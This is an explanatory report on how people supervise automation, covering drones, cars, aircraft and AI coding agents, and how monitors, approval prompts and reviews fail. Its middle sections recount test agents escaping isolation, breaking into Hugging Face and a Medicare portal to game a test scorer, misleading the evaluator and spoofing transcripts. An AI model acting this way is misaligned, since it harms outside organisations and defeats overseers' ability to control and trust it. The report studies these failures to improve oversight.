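*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on aircraft supervision in which participants received messages about what the system was about to do. The messages improved their performance and made them more willing to accept what the system did. The researchers argue that such messages can also help supervisors keep a sense of control.

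People's feeling of control is thought to come partly from preparing and choosing an action, before they see its results. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes this as the link between intention and action, which automation breaks by choosing the action itself. If the system announces what it is about to do, this may partly restore the link, because the supervisor at least knows the intention before the action occurs.

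Whether an announcement leaves time for a veto matters more for safety. If a supervisor needs 2 seconds to read it and realise that the action is wrong, and another 1.5 seconds to cancel, an announcement 4 seconds ahead is just early enough. A car can easily give that much notice of a planned lane change, but it can give none of an emergency swerve. A machine that performs ten actions a second would have to announce 40 of them in advance, more than anyone could read, so announcing changes of goal makes more sense for fast machines.

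Some machines also revise their plans constantly. If half of the manoeuvres they announce never happen, supervisors will probably learn to ignore the announcements. The designer could make the machine carry out any manoeuvre it has announced, but it would then be less able to react to new information.

Greater acceptance is useful when the system is right, since people may otherwise switch it off and lose its help. But it is a poor measure of supervision, because a supervisor who accepts everything will also accept the system's mistakes. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* acknowledges that a feeling of control can be an illusion, and suggests weighing the ethical problems of encouraging such illusions against the benefit of keeping people engaged.

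### Feeling and resisting the machine's commands

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine hold the same control, such as a steering wheel, and each can feel the other's push ("haptic" means relating to touch). A simple version turns the wheel with a force that depends on how far it is from where the machine is trying to put it:

turning force = stiffness × (machine's target angle − current angle)

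With a stiffness of 0.2 newton metres per degree, a machine aiming for 10 degrees to the left will pull a straight wheel left with 2 newton metres of torque. A driver with their hands on the wheel feels at once that the car is about to turn left and roughly how sharply. They can let the wheel turn, or hold it straight by pushing back equally hard. They don't have to reach for anything or switch modes, so they can start overriding the machine as soon as they disagree.

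A stiffer setting makes commands easier to feel but harder to resist. The driver also feels only the command, not the reason for it. A pull to the left feels the same whether the car is avoiding a ladder or following the wrong lane marking, so the driver still has to look at the road. Gilbert and colleagues' joystick experiment tested only whether supervisors could feel the commands, because they could not push back.

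Studies of driver support have found both benefits and side effects. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on touch cues in cars, describes a study of an accelerator pedal that gave drivers continuous feedback about the distance to the car ahead. In critical situations, they were faster at tasks such as choosing a CD track and kept the same distance as drivers without the feedback. Forces on the steering wheel have helped drivers stay in lane through bends, especially when they could not see the road just in front of the car, but this support may encourage speeding. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites studies in which drivers with driving support made fewer control movements and became less engaged.

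Pandey's own experiment used vibrations, which are closer to a display than to shared control because drivers have to learn what each one means. Participants played the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself, and some felt vibrations that represented five kinds of road and traffic situation. Those who felt vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often than those without them, and both groups did about equally well at the game. Looking up less is convenient when the cues are correct, but it gives drivers fewer chances to notice when a cue is wrong. The cues also described what was happening on the road rather than what the car was trying to do.

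### Explaining what several drones are doing

A supervisor of several machines may have to read several explanations at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using a system in which drones search for missing people. A drone might fly lower and slower when it detects mist, or switch from searching to tracking when it detects a person. The display showed an explanation of each change without the supervisor having to ask.

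The first version gave too much information. Of 26 students who reviewed recordings of it, 83% could not understand or check all the events happening at once. The researchers then put a short label beside each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response. A larger box with details and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

They tested the new version on 78 online participants without drone experience, who each watched one of five recordings of about 90 seconds, and on seven people with experience, who watched all five. When a single drone responded correctly to mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. When two drones changed their behaviour at once, 64% of the online participants given short explanations followed both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. The online participants' most common complaint was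 that things happened too fast.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving supervisors only the information they need for an immediate decision. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak because the short and detailed explanations appeared in different recordings, and with about 16 people per recording, the difference comes to two or three people.

The results for recordings with false detections were more worrying. In one, a drone's software mistook an object on the ground for a person, and the drone began tracking it. Among the online participants, 87.5% correctly inferred the drone's current goal, which was to track what it had identified as a person. But they answered only 23% of the questions about the actual state of the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% in the recording where a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted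 that a person was there.

Most online participants looked at the video or mentioned wanting to. When two drones reported events, only about 20% said they had viewed the video from both. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. The study could not establish this, because every recording included some explanation and people might have made the same errors without one. The study does show that a supervisor can understand a machine's goal quickly and still miss that the goal is based on a mistake.

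### When a display makes errors harder to notice

A display can also show the wrong goal. If the drone supervisor's screen takes its label from the mission orders, it will show "approved tank" whichever vehicle the drone is chasing, so the label provides no evidence about the drone's actual goal. A supervisor who knows this will ignore the label and take 2.2 seconds, as before.

A supervisor who trusts the label will take longer to recognise a wrong goal. If they treat the label as 100 times more likely to appear when the drone has the right goal than when it has the wrong one, their odds of a wrong goal fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9,900. They then need 18 glimpses, or 3.6 seconds, and would have been quicker without the label. The same could happen with the game-playing program that learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, because a label based on its training would have been "collect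 the coin".

If the label came instead from the drone's target-recognition software, it would show that the drone had switched to another vehicle. But if the software mistook an ambulance for a tank, the label would still read "tank". A safer design marks the point the drone is steering towards and shows live video of what is there. The supervisor can then compare the target with the orders without relying on the software's description of it.

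Even a good warning can make the faults it misses harder to catch. For example, a warning might appear for 90% of wrong goals and 0.9% of right ones, making it 100 times more likely when the goal is wrong. When it appears, the supervisor needs 1.0 second to recognise a wrong goal, as in the first example. When it doesn't, its absence suggests that the goal is right, so the supervisor needs 15 glimpses, or 3.0 seconds. The average time for wrong goals falls from 2.2 to 1.2 seconds, but one wrong goal in ten takes longer to recognise than it did without the warning. If the time budget is 2.5 seconds, the supervisor now recognises those goals too late because of the warning.

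Displays that work as intended may carry a similar risk. In Skraaning and Jamieson's third nuclear experiment, operators had separate screens showing the activities of automation that ran the whole plant. They reported no extra workload, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. They may have been watching these screens instead of the plant, though the results don't establish the reason.

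*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved people's performance when they worked with a robot on a physical task. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since software that can plan a path to reveal a goal can plan one to suggest a different goal. Motion can also mislead when the designer doesn't intend it to, because a detour round an obstacle the supervisor can't see may look like a deliberate move towards something else.

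Showing the evidence alongside the explanation helps only if people can judge it independently. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang added video frames to the detailed explanation box so that supervisors could check a drone's decision without searching the screen. Some participants said they looked at those frames instead of the live video. Because the frames were those relevant to the drone's decision, they may show why the software detected a person but leave out a later view that clearly shows the object is a ball.

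## Supervising AI agents that work through software

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (the technology behind chatbots) to take actions such as running commands, editing files or using a website. A drone's supervisor can check an explanation against live video, but an agent's supervisor usually has only text to check, much of it written by the agent. The agent may write a plan, progress comments and a final summary, and any of these can differ from what it did.

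A supervisor can often tell what a machine is aiming for by watching it move. For example, a robot arm heading for the wrong cup has to cross the table first. When a software agent runs a command that deletes a folder, there is no movement to watch, so the supervisor has to infer what the agent intends from its earlier actions or from what it has written.

Agents can also work for longer than most people will watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand nearly doubled in three months, to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* describes users of such systems as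 managing outcomes and constraints instead of individual steps. In Sheridan's scheme, they do more planning and teaching, and have much more to monitor than they can read.

### Four points at which a person can step in

| Point | What the person judges | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent proposes | The agent waits | The agent may depart from the plan |
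| Approving each action | One command or edit | The agent waits | The purpose is hard to see, and people stop reading |
| Interrupting a run | The work so far | The agent carries on | Somebody has to be watching |
| Reviewing the result | The finished work | The result can wait, but actions already taken stand | It may be too late to prevent harm |

An approval prompt shows only the agent's next action, without the goal that a plan would show. A request to delete a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or has mistaken the folder for another one. To tell the difference, the supervisor has to remember the preceding steps, which may be difficult after many prompts.

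Users seem to treat Claude Code's plans differently from its requests to perform a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the requests. The 39% suggests that people read the plans, but it is not a count of errors caught, because someone may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach.

Approving a plan doesn't fully settle what an agent will do, because the agent may have to improvise when it finds something nobody knew at the start, such as a failing test or a missing file. A designer could require the agent to get approval again whenever its goal or method changes, but this only works if something detects the change.

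### What happens to approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out what people would do with a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when testers had already seen 50 or more prompts.

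An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the check allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check would have blocked a harmless one.

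Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their own settings and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could explain the difference. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

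The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people give those few prompts far more attention than the testers gave theirs.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An organisation may therefore believe that its staff are approving an agent's actions when they have set it to act without their approval.

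### Interrupting an agent

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic found that newer users let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving every step but keep watching and intervene when necessary. The data fit equally well with users watching less. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the prompt, but without prompts, users can correct it during a turn only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise either way. The data also come from people who kept using the product, and an interruption rate does not measure how many errors went unnoticed.

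Users mostly interrupted for reasons other than an emergency. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

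The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When the agent asks, the supervisor does not have to notice the problem first, but an agent that has misunderstood its task without any sign of uncertainty will not ask.

Human supervision seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. Among actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. However, some of these developers may have had people checking the work where Anthropic couldn't see it.

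### When agents write more than people can review

A programmer can let an agent work undisturbed and then inspect the result. In most companies the result is a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main program. The pull request works as an approval gate for the code, provided that somebody reads it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company met the target in the tenth month.

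| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times the baseline. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

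The percentages understate the change because the total also grew, to about 310 pull requests for every 100 before. On that scale, the number with a human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The company merged nearly as large a share of pull requests as before, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. The missing reviews may not have been catching much, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same problems. The damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes and code that nobody will understand in two years. The median proposed change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so there was more to check in a typical change.

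The researchers studied one company with generous AI budgets and could not isolate what caused the trends in review. The study is strong evidence that review can fail to keep up, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

Individual reviewers may also become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public software projects during 2025. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The median wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, probably because the pull requests spent longer in a queue.

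Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection. If the agents' code improved, a careful reviewer would find less to comment on and would approve more of it. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but this is also consistent with both explanations. The study had no direct measure of code quality to distinguish between them.

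### Nine days to recognise an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

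| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage, found that agents had compromised an internal system and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
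| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the likely attackers |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI found out. It had discovered stolen credentials during an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face, which had been separately investigating the same incident, to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

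OpenAI was right to begin stopping the tests before it had made that connection, because it did not need to know everything the agents had done to see that they should not continue. It could have applied the same reasoning on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when staff had already traced strange activity to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

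Warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, and the June activity was a separate episode. Still, the people involved had days or weeks to respond and ran out of time. Some of the delay happened because information was not handed over properly. One team had noticed the agents' messages in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate their significance.

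The response took longer in a second case. OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI became aware of this in August and notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. When an agent can affect other organisations' systems, the time taken to notify those organisations is part of the intervention time, because they may be the only ones who can limit the damage.

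### Why the agents did it

Identifying the agents responsible did not explain what they were looking for on Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, the obvious explanation was that they were looking for the test answers. Fortune (2026) gave that explanation on 29 July, reporting that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

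On 26 August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators inferred the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

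According to OpenAI's shorter account, most agents already had the correct answer, but some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so continuing the attack could not have raised their scores.

An OpenAI employee who knew how the scorer worked would have had trouble guessing this, because anyone reasoning from what would actually help an agent succeed would think days of useless effort extremely unlikely. The behaviour makes sense only given the agents' false beliefs, much as an automated car's steady speed makes sense once a passenger realises that the car hasn't detected the ladder.

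The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they lacked the answers, OpenAI could try to keep the answers out of reach. If they were worried about the scorer, hiding the answers would do little, and telling agents how the test is scored or giving them an acceptable way to give up might help more. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set that none of its models had ever solved.

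Both motives may have operated, in different agents or at different times, though OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions. METR's evidence is also limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), a repost of the opening of METR's report, says that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. A later Fortune (2026) article reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the earlier warnings.

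METR has called on AI companies to log incidents like this and to investigate what motivated the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The published reports came six weeks after the attack, longer than any supervisor could have waited before intervening, which suggests why such investigations have to happen after the agents have stopped.

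### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This may be the best evidence a supervisor has, because it can reveal a goal before the agent pursues it. During the attack, one agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task to work for the group. Anyone who read those lines at the time would have known something was wrong, however they interpreted the commands.

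OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to mislead the evaluator about cheating. This is encouraging, but investigators who search the reasoning for signs of deception will find cases where the agent wrote about deceiving. A case with nothing suspicious in the text would be much harder to discover.

What a supervisor can conclude from an agent's writing depends on how often agents with the wrong goal reveal it there. Suppose 1% of agents have the wrong goal, and 1% of agents with the right goal write something that looks suspicious.

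| How often a wrong goal shows in the text | Chance of a wrong goal if the text looks suspicious | Chance of a wrong goal if it looks innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% |

In both rows, a suspicious passage is good reason to stop the agent and look more closely, but innocent text is much weaker evidence. In the second row it barely lowers the original 1%, so a supervisor would be wrong to relax after reading it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less dependable guide to the behaviour of its newest model.

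A model's stated reasons may also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive, as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings were. Where possible, supervisors should compare the reasoning with a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined in METR's investigation were spoofed.

### What automated monitors speed up

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the period METR studied. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 194 hours to read them all. Supervisors of large groups of agents therefore depend on monitors, programs that read the agents' logs or reasoning and alert someone when they detect a problem.

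A monitor mainly helps staff notice a problem sooner. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 19 July both led staff to the right test. In June they decided it could continue, and in July they began to shut it down. Receiving the June alert a day earlier would have changed nothing unless staff had also decided differently.

After the incident, OpenAI ran the automated reviewer from its public products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had not been using the reviewer in these tests. The result is a good reason to use it, but records from a known attack contain far more to flag than records of ordinary work. OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors that read agents' reasoning, so their success in finding the same behaviour again is weaker evidence that they would catch unexpected behaviour in future.

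False alarms are the main difficulty on an ordinary day. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of those but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless actions. Staff will receive about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them real. At five minutes each, checking them will take about 84 hours. People who find nothing wrong in more than 99% of alerts will soon treat them as they treat approval prompts.

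A monitor can alert the user less often if it blocks an action and lets the agent try another approach. Claude Code's automated check does this, and goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Such a request deserves more attention than an ordinary prompt because the check has already blocked the agent repeatedly. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and it doesn't ask the user about commands it allows.

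The person who gets the alert still has to work out whether the agent is struggling with a legitimate task or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. They probably weren't following the run, so they start with less context than someone who had approved every step. They could act faster if the alert showed the original instructions, the agent's last few actions and whether other agents had been doing the same. That last item might have mattered most to OpenAI's staff in June, since an agent's odd note to itself becomes a reason to stop the test when hundreds of agents reply to it.

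## Testing whether the supervisor can intervene in time

Anyone who relies on a supervisor to catch a machine's faults is predicting how a person will behave in a situation that may never have happened. Boeing made such a prediction about airline pilots, and Uber about the people in its self-driving test cars. Both were wrong, and investigators have reconstructed the resulting accidents almost second by second.

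### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed that the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with a trim switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

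The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so a pilot flying by hand was also supervising a second system without knowing it existed.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read about 20 degrees too high.

| Time from first MCAS activation | What the aircraft did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min before | The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed | The first officer asked what the problem was |
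| 0 | MCAS pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds | The captain pulled back within 2 seconds and used the trim switch after about 10 |
| 35 s | The automatic movements largely stopped | The crew had extended the flaps again |
| 2 min 54 s | MCAS resumed and activated more than 20 times in six minutes | The crew had retracted the flaps, and the captain kept countering MCAS |
| 8 min 21 s | MCAS continued | The first officer took control and made shorter corrections |
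| 9 min 21 s | The recording ended as the aircraft crashed | |

All 189 people on board died. Every automatic trim movement had been meant to lower the nose, which a sensor wrongly showed as too high. The crew could feel the column getting heavier and could have seen the trim wheel turning beside them. The movements also started when the crew retracted the flaps and stopped when they extended them. That pattern would have been strong evidence for anyone who knew about MCAS, but it meant little to pilots who had never heard of it.

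Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure within one second and react within three more, according to the news site ThePrint. A different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault the day before took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times as long as Boeing had allowed.

The assumption was partly right. On both flights, the captain pulled back on the column within about three seconds. But each captain was reacting to how heavy the column felt, which he could do without understanding the cause. To end the problem, someone had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself and flip the two switches that disconnect its motor.

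The captain who managed this had a third pilot in the cockpit, who pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain concluded that he had a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a procedure that pilots memorise. He was wrong about why the stabiliser was moving, but he would have needed to use the same switches if he had known the real cause. A supervisor does not always need to identify a machine's goal exactly, as long as their explanation leads to the right action.

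The captain of flight 610 kept the aircraft under control for most of the flight without identifying what kept pushing the nose down. When he handed control to the first officer, he did not mention that he had been repeatedly trimming the nose up, and the first officer did not trim nearly enough. Anyone judging the captain only by whether the aircraft stayed level would have thought he was coping.

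Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The NTSB found that the tests therefore left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, including the shaking column and the speed and altitude alerts. The test pilots had to deal with one clear symptom, which the Lion Air crews had to pick out from several. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

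The second crash happened on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor failure after leaving Addis Ababa. By then, American regulators had told pilots what such a failure would look like and which switches to use. The crew discussed the switches after the second activation and apparently used them soon after. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column and could not correct the stabiliser's position with the manual wheel.

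SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry on an aviation safety website, adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout. The pilots found it harder to oppose the nose-down force and eventually could not. The recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

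This crew identified the fault far sooner than either Lion Air crew. They ran into difficulty afterwards because the switches stopped MCAS but did not undo what it had already done. They would have passed a simulator test that ended when the pilots reached for the switches.

The chairman of the NTSB said that the pilots in both crashes had not responded as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had expected. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. It based its recommendations on preliminary accident reports and did not assess whether the pilots had acted properly.

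### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One supervisor, whom Uber called an operator, sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cabin video.

| Time before impact | What the car's software did | What the supervisor did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down towards her phone |
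| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 s | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
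| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had tracked the pedestrian all along, but it discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

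Uber introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over. Without an alert, she would have had one second to notice the danger, realise that the car was not going to brake, and act. If braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber's software allowed, up to 7 metres per second squared. If it could not, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

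How much time she had depends on the moment it is measured from. Police calculated that the car could brake on that road at about 9 metres per second squared. At 43 mph (69 km/h), it needed about 21 metres to stop, roughly the distance it covered in the last 1.1 seconds before impact. Someone who noticed the pedestrian when the software did would have had about 4.5 seconds to get the brakes fully on, but the alert came 0.9 seconds after the last point at which full braking could have stopped the car in time.

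The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This seems reasonable, because investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was much better than it appeared in the car's video. However, even an attentive supervisor would have had to decide whether the car had detected the pedestrian. Uber expected its staff to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software made an error. Such an instruction leaves less time to intervene, because the supervisor has to become more certain before acting.

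The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber prohibited. A designer also needs to know how often supervisors will be inattentive, and Uber was poorly placed to find out because managers rarely checked the recordings from its cabin cameras. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

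### A procedure for testing supervisors

Boeing tested pilots with a simplified fault, and Uber hardly used the evidence it collected about its supervisors. A useful test would put ordinary supervisors through realistic faults they do not expect. For the drones, this could mean a two-hour simulated mission in which nothing goes wrong for the first 90 minutes. Then one drone starts to follow an unapproved vehicle, and the supervisor's screen shows everything it would show in a real mission, including any irrelevant alerts the fault would trigger.

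The participants should be people who will do the job, with the training, shift lengths and other duties they will normally have. The engineers who built the system are poor substitutes because they know its weaknesses. Supervisors can agree in advance that tests may happen in the next few months, without knowing when they will happen or what kind they will be.

The faults in a test also have to be rare, because people are more likely to miss rare ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images of luggage for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports already test screeners during ordinary work by adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. A similar test could work for an AI agent's supervisor. Software would insert a harmful command among the agent's real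 ones, and block it even if the supervisor approved it.

The person running the test should time each stage separately.

| Stage | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | When the supervisor first looks at the relevant part of the screen and stops doing other tasks |
| Naming the goal | What they think the machine is doing when the test pauses |
| Deciding | What they say they intend to do, asked during the same pause |
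| Acting | When they first use a control, and which one |
| Effect | When the machine reaches a safe state |

Looking at something does not prove that a person has noticed it. Timing when a person can name the goal is harder, because a question such as "What is the drone following?" reveals that something may be wrong. One solution is to ask each person only once and vary when the question comes. The tester could pause after 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, with a different group of 50 people for each delay. If 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the people in the respective groups name the right vehicle, half of supervisors need no more than about two seconds to recognise it. The pause interrupts these people's responses, so other participants have to go through the fault without one to provide response times.

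Measuring the time to recognize a problem separately from the time to intervene shows what to fix. If most supervisors recognize within two seconds that a drone is chasing the wrong vehicle but take another six seconds to stop it, they may need a better stop button or clearer permission to use it.

The test also has to count needless interventions, because a supervisor who pressed stop every ten seconds would catch nearly every fault in time. It should include surprising behaviour that is correct, such as a drone that turns towards the trees because the approved tank has gone there. If supervisors stop that drone as often as the faulty one, they are reacting to the turn without working out why the drone made it. This may still be acceptable where a stop does little harm, but response times alone would not reveal it.

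The tester should analyse each person's first fault separately from later ones. Drivers in the takeover experiments responded about one second faster the next time, and a rare real fault will be more like the first.

### Why the average response is a poor guide

Response times usually have a long tail, in which a few people take much longer than the rest. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, describes this pattern fairly well. Its two parameters are the median and the log standard deviation, σ (sigma), which describes the spread.

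Suppose supervisors have a median response time of 2.5 seconds and σ is 0.5. Their mean response is about 2.8 seconds, so a designer who allows 4 seconds may feel that there is plenty of margin. The share of late responses comes from the number of standard deviations between the median and the allowance:

z = (ln 4 − ln 2.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.94

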